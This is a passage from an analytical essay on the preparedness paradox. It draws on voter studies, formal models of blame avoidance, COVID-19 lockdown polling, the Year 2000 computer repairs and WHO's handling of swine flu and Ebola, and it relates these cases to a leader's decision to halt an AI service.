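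In one study, people judged an imaginary governor who was seeking re-election. The governor had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, or had refused to do so. Spending more on prevention increased support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

Survey answers have no consequences for the respondent, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures referred 11 disaster preparedness measures to voters at general elections. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period, but with so few measures, one more defeat would have erased the difference. One of them, a $4.1 billion bond for flood control in California, passed in 2006 with 64% of the vote. Gilens and colleagues count it as evidence that voters support prevention. Healy and Malhotra point out that experts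 had warned about California's levees before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, but large-scale action came only afterwards.

The survey's wording limits what it can show about the preparedness paradox. It defined disaster prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which assumes that a disaster is coming and that the spending will work, so respondents did not have to consider whether the spending was needless. Their answers show that people like prevention beforehand, but the paradox concerns what they think of it afterwards, when nothing has happened.

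Other surveys found support for preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, and information about past losses could increase support for preparedness. But legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the legislators also wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

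Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and found no consistent link between living through a disaster and valuing preparedness, whether they used people's own accounts or records of disasters in the places where they lived. Patient people were more willing to invest in preparedness. In one experiment, a proposed dam would prevent about $20 million of flood damage, at a randomly assigned cost of $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. People's support depended on the cost, and in general they were more willing to invest when they learned that prevention was cheap or effective.

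When Bechtel and Mannino asked people to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, the median person gave 48% to preparedness. Federal spending between 1985 and 2010 was far from that split, with about thirty times as much going to relief as to preparedness.

If suffering a disaster does not make people value prevention, a late halt may not make the public more willing to accept an early one next time. Opinion in New Orleans after Katrina partly supports this worry. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, though, so the real fall was probably smaller.

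Most of this evidence is consistent with voters failing to reward prevention because they do not know about it, since people favour it when someone tells them about it. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders, which may have made the spending easier to notice. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in these counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

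Legislators' false beliefs about voters may also keep spending low. But legislators who misjudge what voters want can still be right that prevention wins few votes. If voters don't hear about a new levee, a legislator loses no votes by neglecting it. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials should feel emboldened to invest more in prevention. Doing so will help them win votes only if they can also get voters to notice the investment.

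### Blame avoidance

Political scientists call it blame avoidance when a politician puts escaping blame ahead of winning credit or making good policy. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), R. Kent Weaver argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, so a politician who helps one group by hurting another tends to lose support overall. Politicians therefore try to keep awkward choices off the agenda or pass them to someone else. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) adds that officials may give up an activity because it could go wrong, which would favour a halt.

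Some research on the economy and elections suggests that voters punish losses more than they reward gains. Howard Bloom and Douglas Price found in 1975 that American voters punished the president's party in congressional elections when incomes fell, but gave it little reward when incomes rose. Later studies have not always found this difference.

Disaster spending only partly fits the theory. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that the government had turned towards relief partly because of criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew. Critics had attacked its failure to help victims rather than its failure to prepare, so relief was a way to avoid blame as well as to win votes.

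The county results, however, show credit for relief much more clearly than blame for damage. When damage rose from $10 to $100 per person, the president's party lost about 0.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance, though the 95% confidence interval extends to a loss of about 0.45 points. If voters react this weakly to the size of a disaster, blame could grow far more slowly than harm, which is the assumption behind the 20% blame threshold in the AI company example.

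But presidents do not cause hurricanes, and voters may react more strongly when a disaster follows a leader's decision to let a technology continue. They may also punish a response that visibly fails. The government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast after Katrina, yet the president's party, the Republicans, lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that early reports of a bungled response had already settled voters' opinion of the administration, although many other issues also affected those elections.

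### When rational voters punish prevention

Voters can discourage prevention without being ignorant or biased. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a formal model in which politicians know their own motives but voters do not. The voters are fully rational and know that politicians spend too little on prevention. They still re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

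A simpler example with invented numbers illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that 20% of politicians would profit privately from building flood defences, and the other 80% are honest. Honest politicians build only when the engineering evidence calls for it, which is 30% of the time. Self-serving politicians build 90% of the time. Voters can see the building work but cannot judge the evidence. The probability that a politician who builds is self-serving is then:

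(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

The probability of being dishonest is about 3% for a politician who does not build and 20% for an unknown challenger. Voters who want an honest politician should therefore keep one who does not build and replace one who does, even though the one who builds is probably honest.

Honest politicians who want to keep their jobs will then build less often than the evidence warrants. If honest politicians build only 10% of the time, the probability that a politician who builds is self-serving rises to 69%, which makes building even riskier for honest ones. Self-serving politicians also have a reason to avoid building. In the end hardly anyone builds, and nearly everyone wins re-election. Voters know they have too little protection, but a challenger would face the same pressure.

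This happens because voters cannot tell needed defences from needless ones. If they could judge the evidence themselves, honest politicians could build defences without arousing suspicion. A leader who halts a technology may arouse the same suspicion if the halt happens to hurt a competitor.

Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, modelled a different problem, in which voters cannot see preventive action and judge a politician's ability by outcomes. If a crisis is rare enough, a politician who wants to stay in office neglects to prepare for it and works on whatever produces results in normal times. For example, a flood that comes on average once in 50 years has about an 8% chance of happening during a four-year term, so in about 92% of terms, preparing for it does nothing for the politician's reputation.

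Publicity would help in Fox and Van Weelden's model, because voters could then see who had prepared. In Gailmard and Patty's model, however, voters punish extra spending that they can see. The experiment with the imaginary governor supports the case for publicity, since people rewarded prevention when they knew about it. Respondents in the same survey did not find the risk of misspent money a compelling reason to prefer relief.

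But an imaginary governor has no personal stake in the spending, and people do respond to leaders' motives when they can see them. *Who Do You Trust?* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2023) used a game in which citizens could pay to prevent a disaster. Only the leaders knew how much prevention cost, and they could exaggerate it. According to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, citizens trusted leaders less and paid less for prevention when the leaders stood to gain from exaggerating. Publicity may therefore work best for leaders who clearly have nothing to gain.

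### The popularity of the first COVID-19 lockdowns

In March 2020, several European governments imposed lockdowns, an extremely costly precaution, and became more popular. *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) used a survey that happened to be running in 15 countries while seven of them imposed national lockdowns. People who answered just after a lockdown began were about 4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the leader's party than people who answered just before. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy rose by about 3% of the scale. Closing schools or workplaces had no such effect.

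Public support for leaders who imposed lockdowns is strong evidence that burdensome action is not always unpopular. Bol and colleagues believe citizens understood that the lockdowns were necessary and rewarded the leaders responsible. The reward came within days, before anyone could know how many lives the lockdowns would save, so people cannot have been judging the results.

Voters may not have been rewarding the decision to lock down either. De Vries, Bakker and colleagues (2021), in *Crisis signaling*, used a survey that was under way in France, Germany, Poland and Spain when Italy locked down on 9 March. Support for the four governments rose afterwards, even before they had imposed their own lockdowns. De Vries and colleagues suggest that Italy's lockdown alarmed people, who rallied to whoever was in charge.

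Bol and colleagues considered a similar explanation and found no sign that support rose with the number of deaths. But a lockdown at home is also alarming, so in their survey it is hard to separate approval of the decision from the fear it caused. Either way, drastic action did not hurt these leaders at first. News from Italy had already shown people what might happen if their own governments did nothing, an advantage that leaders deciding whether to halt a technology often lack.

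Herrera and colleagues tracked government approval in 35 countries and found that it rose at first, then fell where cases kept growing, especially where governments had not taken strict measures. Voters apparently punished inaction when they could see the harm. LSE (2022) found a similar early rise in support for governing parties in 23 EU countries and the UK. People later complained about slow vaccination as well as lockdowns that many thought excessive.

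According to the University of Cambridge's *Support for populist politics ‘collapsed’ during the pandemic*, non-populist leaders' ratings had on average returned to around their pre-pandemic level by late 2021, while populists' ratings were 10 points lower than in spring 2020. Incumbents lost elections around the world in 2024, but Fortune (2024) also mentions high prices and migration, so these defeats are weak evidence of how voters judged lockdowns.

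Patience with the restrictions also declined. In late March 2020, slightly more Austrians wanted stricter rules than looser ones. *The Austrian Corona Panel Project* reports that by early June 28% thought the measures too strong or too extreme, though most still considered them adequate. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* reports that in surveys in seven European countries and the United States, fatigue grew with time and with the strictness of the rules, and also when the pandemic eased. Growing tired of a precaution as the danger recedes resembles the preparedness paradox, because a lockdown that works reduces the infections that justified it. But it is also reasonable to want fewer restrictions when there is less disease to prevent.

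People sometimes gave the government credit when the danger receded. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* found that 27.7% of people in England had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the government to control COVID-19 just before the third lockdown, when cases were at their highest. The figure was 44.0% in late March 2021, when cases were low and the restrictions were starting to ease. Vaccination was well under way by then, so people may have been crediting the government for the vaccines rather than the lockdown.

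## The Year 2000 computer repairs and how they were remembered

In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars to stop computers from failing when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. Very little failed, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or no disaster was coming. The Year 2000 (Y2K) repairs resembled a halt in that their cost was certain and little went wrong afterward, although the computers kept running. Some countries and firms did far less than others, which gives a rare chance to see what happened without the precaution.

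### The fault and its repair

Computer memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers stored years as two digits, such as 64 for 1964. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, programmers expected this flaw to disappear as owners replaced their computers and programs. However, many owners kept the old programs.

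Suppose a pension program finds a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1934, it gives the right answer in 1999 and a wrong one a year later:

1999: 99 − 34 = 65

2000: 00 − 34 = −34

The program might stop when it calculates a negative age, or it might ignore the minus sign, treat the pensioner as 34 and cut off the pension. With all four digits, it correctly calculates 2000 − 1934 = 66.

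Programmers had to find every two-digit year and make it four digits. This was simple in principle, but, as The New York Review of Books explained, dates could be buried in obscure places in many kinds of program. In its guide *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, told federal agencies to list their most important systems, plan how to convert them and set aside enough resources for testing. Testers checked each repaired program alone, then with the programs that shared its data, and finally ran the whole chain of work from end to end.

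A cheaper method, called windowing, left the two digits in place and added a rule for determining the century. With a pivot year of 30, for example, the program reads 29 as 2029 and 34 as 1934. The pension calculation then works, but two programs with different pivot years can read the same date a century apart. Microchips inside medical devices and factory controls were even harder to check, because often nobody knew whether they used dates.

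Willemssen, a director at the General Accounting Office, testified to Congress in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) that by October 1999 federal agencies reported that 99% of their critical systems were ready, up from 19% in August 1997.

### What the repairs cost

The federal government's estimate of its costs rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999, according to earlier testimony also titled *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*. By December 1999, the Office of Management and Budget expected the total for 1996 to 2000 to be $8.4 billion (Government Executive, *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000*, 1999).

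Estimates for everyone else vary more, because organisations never agreed on what to count. Many assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code. Most of the estimates below come from *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The worldwide figure of $200 billion comes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded to coordinate national efforts.

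| Who made the estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | about $100 billion | |
| Gartner Group, consultants | $150–225 billion | |
| International Data Corporation, market researchers | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | | $200 billion (private sector only) |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | | $500 billion |

In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, Commerce Department economists Brown and Campbell (1999) calculated that the $100 billion cost of the repairs came to about $365 for each American. They added that some of this money may have gone on software and equipment that firms would have bought later anyway, which would make the true cost of the precaution lower.

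### What failed in January 2000

Shortly after midnight Greenwich Mean Time, the US military could no longer process information from one of its satellite intelligence systems because of a fault in a ground station. The system was fully working again on 3 January. Systems that warn airports of sudden changes in wind failed at eight sites, including Chicago, Denver and LaGuardia in New York. Staff restarted them, which took more than two hours at one site. A software fault at a bank delayed at least $50 million in payments to hospitals and nursing facilities by a day.

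Willemssen thought the most widespread failure was in credit card processing. More than 7,000 small merchants and mail-order businesses had not upgraded the same payment program, and they charged customers twice in over 470,000 transactions. The program's maker said it had told users in February 1999 that they would need the upgrade.

The Senate committee listed hundreds of smaller incidents, though it could not verify each one or confirm that Y2K was the cause. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. Egypt reported failures in dialysis machines, and a bone-density device at a Japanese university got patients' ages wrong.

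Some of the harm came from the repairs themselves. New software meant to fix the problem put so many errors into Milwaukee's telephone directory that the company had to reprint a section. Lamonts Apparel, a chain of 38 department stores, spent $10 million on new cash registers and other equipment, partly to deal with Y2K, and then filed for bankruptcy, which it blamed on slow sales and the unexpected cost of its Y2K repairs.

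The Senate committee concluded that the effort was justified and the spending necessary, because the testimony and research it had seen in 1998 and early 1999 made doing nothing look too risky. Willemssen, of the General Accounting Office, also told Congress that the federal government's efforts had paid off. Both had reasons to defend the repairs, since the committee had held 35 hearings to encourage them and Willemssen's office had issued more than 160 reports and statements on the problem.

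The committee sensibly judged the spending by what people knew when they decided on it. It also admitted that two predictions had been wrong. Other countries had fewer failures than it expected, and tests in late 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001% for embedded chips, while earlier forecasts had been 2–3%, at least 2,000 times as high.

### Countries and firms that did little

The economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the danger before January 2000, argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. His best evidence is that places that did little had no serious trouble. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. American and Australian officials warned their citizens about travelling to some unprepared countries and planned to withdraw embassy staff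 from them. Many small businesses and schools in richer countries had not prepared either, and they reopened in January with few problems.

If each unprepared country had a 10% chance of serious failure, any one of them would have a 90% chance of avoiding it, so a single country's escape would prove little. But the chance that thirty such countries would all escape is only about 4%, so the general lack of serious failures is evidence that the danger was smaller than officials feared. This evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests, because many countries used the same software and could fail or escape together.

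In Italy, court computer systems broke down in Naples and Venice, and one in Bari erased its data for 1999. These failures were only nuisances, and they support Quiggin's view that most organisations could have chosen to "fix on failure", waiting for a fault to appear and then repairing it.

Quiggin also pointed out that many organisations, some of them poorly prepared, had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999 with no reported failures of critical systems. The Gartner Group had predicted that 35% of failures would happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical failures had been reported, Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

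This argument is too strong, because the quiet months of 1999 made a catastrophe less likely but couldn't rule out a few serious failures. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 was one, and failures happened independently, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing none that year, and about two would be likely in 2000. Many of the systems that handled the new financial year had also been repaired, and some systems use only the calendar year.

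### What the defenders can show

Defenders of the repairs argue that latecomers did more than it seemed and benefited from work done elsewhere. The International Y2K Cooperation Center calculated that repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996. By the end it cost a few cents, because programmers had written tools that automated much of the work. Early testers had also identified which power stations, lifts and telephone systems contained risky chips, so later testers did not have to check everything again. Multinational companies repaired their foreign offices, and many organisations abroad set their computers' clocks back to gain time.

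Quiggin replied that if Italy could borrow other countries' work so cheaply, Australia should have done the same. That is a fair criticism of Australia, but not every country could have waited for another to go first, because someone had to write the tools and discover that most chips were safe.

Borrowed work does not explain all the differences in spending either. The center adjusted each country's spending for the number of automated systems it had, and the resulting index still ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. The center attributed the gap to greater dependence on computers in some countries, costs that were easier to see in some places than in others, and the falling price of repairs. It did not show how much each factor contributed.

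Another defence is that many organisations fixed their failures without telling anyone. Senator Robert Bennett, who had chaired the Senate committee, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The committee noticed that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had found many in countries such as Australia, Britain and Germany. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K faults, but the public had heard of almost none.

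Hidden failures show that the fault was common, but they also support Quiggin's argument. If companies could repair failed systems before customers noticed, waiting for a failure was often a reasonable plan.

The duplicate card charges are the clearest sign that repairs mattered, because the merchants responsible had not upgraded a program that others had. If nobody had upgraded, there would presumably have been many more duplicates. Even so, officials at two major card companies said by 26 January that they had corrected the vast majority of those that occurred. Failures in larger systems might have done more damage. A reader who had worked on the repairs, commenting on Quiggin's later blog post *Y2K*, suspected that without them Australia's welfare systems would have crashed or left many people unpaid. The reader thought the faults would have taken hours or days to correct, which is well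 short of a national collapse but serious for someone waiting for a benefit.

A quiet new year also did not always mean that an unrepaired system worked. Kazakhstan could not afford to replace faulty equipment at one power station, so staff ran the process by hand, with 250 devices to control at every power unit. The electricity stayed on, so a count of power cuts would not include the extra work caused by leaving the equipment unrepaired.

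### Needless or oversized

Two criticisms of the repairs are easy to confuse. One is that they were needless, and computers would have worked just as well without them. The other is that they were oversized, and a smaller programme would have prevented nearly as much harm. The first is false, since unrepaired programs did fail in January 2000. The second is probably true, at least in hindsight, and Quiggin makes it. He accepts that it would have made sense to work vigorously on critical systems and fix the rest only when they failed. He also conceded, blogging as John Q (2006) in *The misallocation of scepticism*, that some of the money had bought new computers.

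The harm threshold applies to each repair as well as to the whole programme. Suppose it cost $100 to check one embedded chip. If 2.5% of chips failed, a check was worth making when a failure would do more than $4,000 of damage. If only 0.001% failed, the damage would have to exceed $10 million. Checking the chips in office lifts could therefore be sensible given the forecasts of 1998 but wasteful given the test results of late 1999.

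It is hard to say what share of the money was wasted, because the available totals do not separate critical systems from trivial ones. Quiggin says neither Australia nor the United States compared the costs and benefits afterwards. Australia had spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and the official account of that spending ran to 17 pages.

The savings from acting on the evidence of 1999 are easier to estimate. Brown and Campbell put American spending at about $30 billion a year in 1998 and 1999. Quiggin thinks the evidence was enough to justify a cheaper approach early in 1999 and was decisive by the middle of the year. Stopping all repairs at the start of 1999 would have saved at most about $30 billion of the $100 billion, and stopping in the middle of the year would have saved at most about $15 billion. The real savings would have been smaller because critical systems still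 needed work.

Much of the remaining $70 billion may also have been wasted, but a critic can call the spending a bad decision only on the basis of what people knew in 1998 or earlier. Quiggin does make some arguments of that kind, noting that programs had mishandled leap years for decades without causing disasters and that engineers usually design dangerous machines to fail safely. These arguments would have justified trying fix on failure with unimportant systems from the start, but a bank could not have used them to determine whether its payment system would survive.

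Software offers an unusual way to test what would have happened without repairs. An organisation could have kept an unrepaired copy of a program, run it on a separate computer with the date set to 2000, and recorded what broke. This would not have shown how failures might spread between organisations, but it would have distinguished many necessary repairs from needless ones. After some other precautions, investigators can look for physical evidence. For example, a power company that shuts off a line in high winds can then inspect it for damage that could have started a fire.

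### Why blame favoured the repairs

Managers facing Y2K were in the opposite position to the leader in the AI company example, who expected more blame for acting on a weak warning than was good for the company. Quiggin argues that a manager who recommended fix on failure would get little credit for saving money and might be blamed for any breakdown in January 2000. Repairing everything was safe, because the manager could credit the repairs if nothing happened. In the model, A (the blame for taking the precaution) was close to zero and B (the blame for a disaster) was large, so the blame threshold was very low.

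In Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000), Anne Reed, chief information officer at the US Agriculture Department, linked the department's progress on Year 2000 repairs to the realisation that neglecting the problem would stop programmes and that managers would have to answer for it.

The threat of lawsuits increased the pressure. Jurors could easily understand a well-known fault with a complete, though expensive, cure. Quiggin thinks this helps explain why English-speaking countries, which rely heavily on lawsuits to compensate people, reacted most strongly. But lawsuits can be only part of the explanation, because Sweden came top of the international spending index, and some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States. In July 1999, Congress passed a law to discourage frivolous Y2K lawsuits, but organisations had already spent most of the money.

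An experiment by Baron and Hershey suggests that people may favour a precaution even when it is useless. They described a woman with a 5% chance of having cancer, whose doctor had agreed with her not to treat it immediately unless the chance was at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. After a positive result, the chance of cancer would be:

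(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

This is still below 20%, so no result could justify treatment, and the X-ray had costs and risks. Yet 41 students, using a scale from −30 to 30, gave the doctor who ordered it an average of 16.8 when the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 when she had cancer. A doctor who skipped the X-ray averaged −1.0 when she was healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. Outcomes affected the ratings, but in both cases the students rated the doctor higher for ordering the useless test. Probably few of them did the calculation, and few people who judged a manager's Y2K budget could have done a similar one.

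The repairs also lacked some of the features that make a halt unpopular. Their cost was spread across many budgets, and most customers could keep using the service while programmers worked on it. The deadline was fixed, so managers could not put off the decision indefinitely. Switching off a running AI service takes it away from customers at once, and there may be no date by which everyone will know whether the danger was real.

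### How the memory changed

By 6 January 2000, some people were claiming that the bug had never existed and that computer consultants had invented the scare, according to Rankin (2000) in his New Zealand column *Rankin On Thursday*. Rankin thought the benefits of the repairs had exceeded the costs. In February, the International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that the main problem for national coordinators was now second-guessing by people who had not taken part. The World Health Organization later faced similar accusations of overreaction after the swine flu pandemic.

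Five years later, Quiggin wrote that people widely accepted that the sceptics had been proved right. Writing as John Q (2009) in *An echo of Y2K*, he called the problem "largely spurious" and its handling a fiasco. But the opposing view persisted, and in 2022 Juliette Kayyem used the repairs to illustrate the preparedness paradox. Both writers had a position to defend, so their views are better evidence of how the argument developed than of what the public believed.

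Both accounts tend to shift the dispute from how large the danger was to whether it was real. A sceptic can conclude from the calm that the bug was a hoax, while a defender can cite it as proof that every dollar was necessary.

Outcome bias may have made the repairs look worse in retrospect. In one of Baron and Hershey's monetary gambles, 40 students judged a man who could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. The students rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 on average if he learned the gamble would have paid nothing, but 9.3 if he learned it would have paid $300. Across all the gambles, the result of the rejected option changed ratings by about 5 points on the 60-point scale, around half as much as the result of the chosen option.

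Paying for repairs resembles taking the $200, since both give up a possible gain to avoid a bad result. The students knew exactly what the man had missed. After Y2K, people who looked at Italy thought they also knew what had been missed, because Italy seemed to show that skipping the repairs would have turned out well.

People are sometimes willing to give credit for a good result. When Aiyer and colleagues repeated Baron and Hershey's heart surgery case, participants held the person who chose the operation more responsible when it succeeded (6.0 on a seven-point scale) than when it failed (5.5). But those participants knew that the patient had been ill and that the operation had worked. Observers of Y2K could not be sure that the computer problem had been serious or that the repairs had fixed it, which may be why the people who did the repairs got so little credit.

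Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and colleagues ran experiments on near misses, events that could easily have done harm but did not. They found that people who escaped harm tended to prepare less for the next danger, unless the description of the escape made clear that it was luck. The failed wind warnings at American airports could be described with or without mention of luck. The Federal Aviation Administration reported that its Y2K faults had not affected safety. Willemssen pointed out that the warning systems had no backup and that their failure could have affected flights in severe weather. Both statements are accurate, but someone who read only the first would have less reason to prepare for another failure.

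## The World Health Organization between swine flu and Ebola

Managers who overspent on Year 2000 repairs never faced the same deadline again, but the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, has to judge new outbreaks every year. In 2009 it raised an alarm over swine flu, and critics accused it of overreacting. In 2014, under the same director-general, Margaret Chan, it waited more than four months before declaring an emergency over Ebola in West Africa. If the criticism caused some of that delay, being blamed for overreacting once can make an institution slower to raise the next alarm.

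Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" with advice from an expert committee. The choice is similar to deciding whether to halt a technology, although a declaration doesn't stop any technology. Other governments may respond by restricting trade and travel, so a declaration is likely to hurt the affected countries straight away, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain. The default is no emergency, and the director-general has to justify declaring one.

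### The swine flu alarm of 2009

WHO declared an emergency over a new H1N1 flu virus in April 2009, and on 11 June its director-general, Margaret Chan, announced that the virus had caused a pandemic. By then laboratories had confirmed nearly 30,000 cases in 74 countries, but only 144 deaths. Chan said she expected the pandemic to be moderately severe, at least at first.

Health officials had spent a decade preparing for a pandemic worse than H1N1 swine flu. According to WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of an independent review chaired by Harvey Fineberg, they had planned mainly for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. H1N1 reached several countries within days, and the vast majority of people who caught it did not need hospital treatment.

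Some governments had agreed in advance to buy vaccine if WHO declared a pandemic. A year later, France and the United Kingdom were trying to get out of vaccine contracts, selling spare doses abroad and holding huge stocks of unused oseltamivir, an antiviral drug. *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reported this and cited an estimate that drug companies had made $7 billion to $10 billion in profit from the vaccines alone. Poorer countries still did not have as much vaccine as they needed, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Pandemic Flu Response*.

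The pandemic looked milder in 2010 than it does now. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but many people who die of flu are never tested. In 2012, Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in The Lancet Infectious Diseases that the virus had killed about 284,500 people in its first year, with a range of roughly 152,000 to 575,000. WHO estimated at the time that an ordinary flu season killed about as many. But about 80% of those who died in the pandemic were under 65, whereas seasonal flu mostly kills older people. About half of the pandemic deaths were in Africa and Southeast Asia. The higher toll makes the alarm look more reasonable, though it doesn't show that France needed so much vaccine.

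### What the critics blamed WHO for

In June 2010, a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly approved a report accusing those handling the pandemic of wasting public money, according to CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions*. *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), a British Medical Journal investigation, reported that some of the experts advising WHO had financial ties to drug companies. Chan replied that commercial interests had never entered her decisions, according to *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010).

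Fineberg's committee found no evidence of malfeasance and thought WHO had performed well in many ways, but it identified serious faults. WHO had no consistent way of describing the pandemic's severity. It officially defined a pandemic by spread alone, yet one of its online documents had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO then altered some of these documents without explanation, which led people to suspect that it had changed the definition. It also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret to protect them from outside pressure, which made it appear to have something to hide.

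The complaints about secrecy and conflicts of interest would have been just as valid in a severe pandemic, but the complaint about wasted money depended much more on the outcome. If H1N1 had been as deadly as H5N1, critics would more likely have asked why there was so little vaccine.

Swine flu is a poor example of the preparedness paradox, because H1N1 caused mostly mild illness before anyone had a vaccine against it. Fineberg wrote that the world had been lucky. Some of the spending was therefore needless, although nobody could have known that in April 2009.

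### Ebola from March to August 2014

WHO announced on 23 March 2014 that Guinea had an Ebola outbreak. The Associated Press later obtained internal messages showing what WHO's staff knew over the following months, and reported them in CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. Two days after the announcement, WHO's Africa director received a memo warning that health workers were dying and that reports of infections had come from Liberia and Sierra Leone.

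By mid-April, at least 100 people had died in Guinea. Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office, told headquarters in Geneva that the known cases were "the tip of an iceberg" and asked for half a dozen experienced responders. Another official, Stella Chungong, wrote that controlling the outbreak would take a drastic change of course. Earlier that month, a WHO spokesman had said publicly that the outbreak was no different from previous ones.

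Around early June, the epidemic became the largest Ebola outbreak on record. On 4 June, WHO scientist Lucien Manga told Sylvie Briand, head of the epidemic diseases department in Geneva, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Briand replied the next day that a declaration would not help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved, and that diplomacy might work better for now. On 10 June, Briand and other senior officials warned Chan that declaring an emergency, or even convening the expert committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act".

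Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, nine weeks after the proposal from Africa. Nearly 1,000 people had died by then, and the total had passed 11,000 by the following May, according to Medical Xpress (2015).

More than nine tenths of the deaths therefore came after the alarm, but it is unclear how many an earlier alarm would have prevented. The United States, Britain, France, China and Cuba promised or sent help after the declaration. Matthieu Kamwa, who had represented WHO in the Democratic Republic of the Congo during an earlier outbreak, believed that sounding the alarm sooner would have saved lives. Bruce Aylward, WHO's top Ebola official, said a declaration was not a sure solution, because people had reacted to this one by wanting to restrict travel instead of sending staff and money.

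### How much the 2009 criticism explains

The best direct evidence comes from the panel of outside experts that WHO appointed to investigate its response to Ebola. In May 2015, the panel said it was still unclear why warnings between May and July 2014 had not led to an adequate response. In its final report in July 2015, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) called the delay unjustifiable and listed well over a dozen reasons for it, including earlier criticism of WHO for declaring an emergency over H1N1.

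The panel had met senior WHO staff, so it may have heard this from people who took part in the decision. But it did not name a source or estimate how much the criticism mattered. No one mentions 2009 in the messages the Associated Press quoted. This is only weak evidence against the claim, since the journalists published only some of the messages and officials may not put in writing that they fear looking alarmist.

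Stronger evidence comes from May 2014, when WHO declared an international emergency over polio, which had returned to war zones such as Syria. The criticism over swine flu had clearly not made WHO unwilling to declare any emergency. It could still have had more influence on the Ebola decision, because polio had been close to eradication and few people were likely to dismiss its return.

Budget cuts are another possible explanation. WHO's outbreak department shrank by about 20% in 2013, and at a meeting on 2 June 2014 one of its scientists described the agency as "overwhelmed with outbreaks". The cuts help explain why WHO sent too few experienced people to Guinea. They do less to explain the late declaration, which needed little money. Senior officials found time to consider declaring an emergency in June and advised against it.

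WHO's regional office for Africa had also lost staff, and Oyewale Tomori, a former WHO employee, complained that competent people there never reached positions where they could act. Yet staff in Africa asked for reinforcements in April and proposed the declaration in June. Weakness in the region may have slowed work on the ground, but headquarters turned the proposal down.

Earlier outbreaks gave officials a better reason to wait, at least in the spring. The panel noted that they had been small and contained, and the largest, in Uganda in 2000, had infected 425 people. An expert relying on that record in March could reasonably have expected this outbreak to die out too. By early June it had passed the Ugandan total, so the record was no longer very reassuring, but Chan waited another two months.

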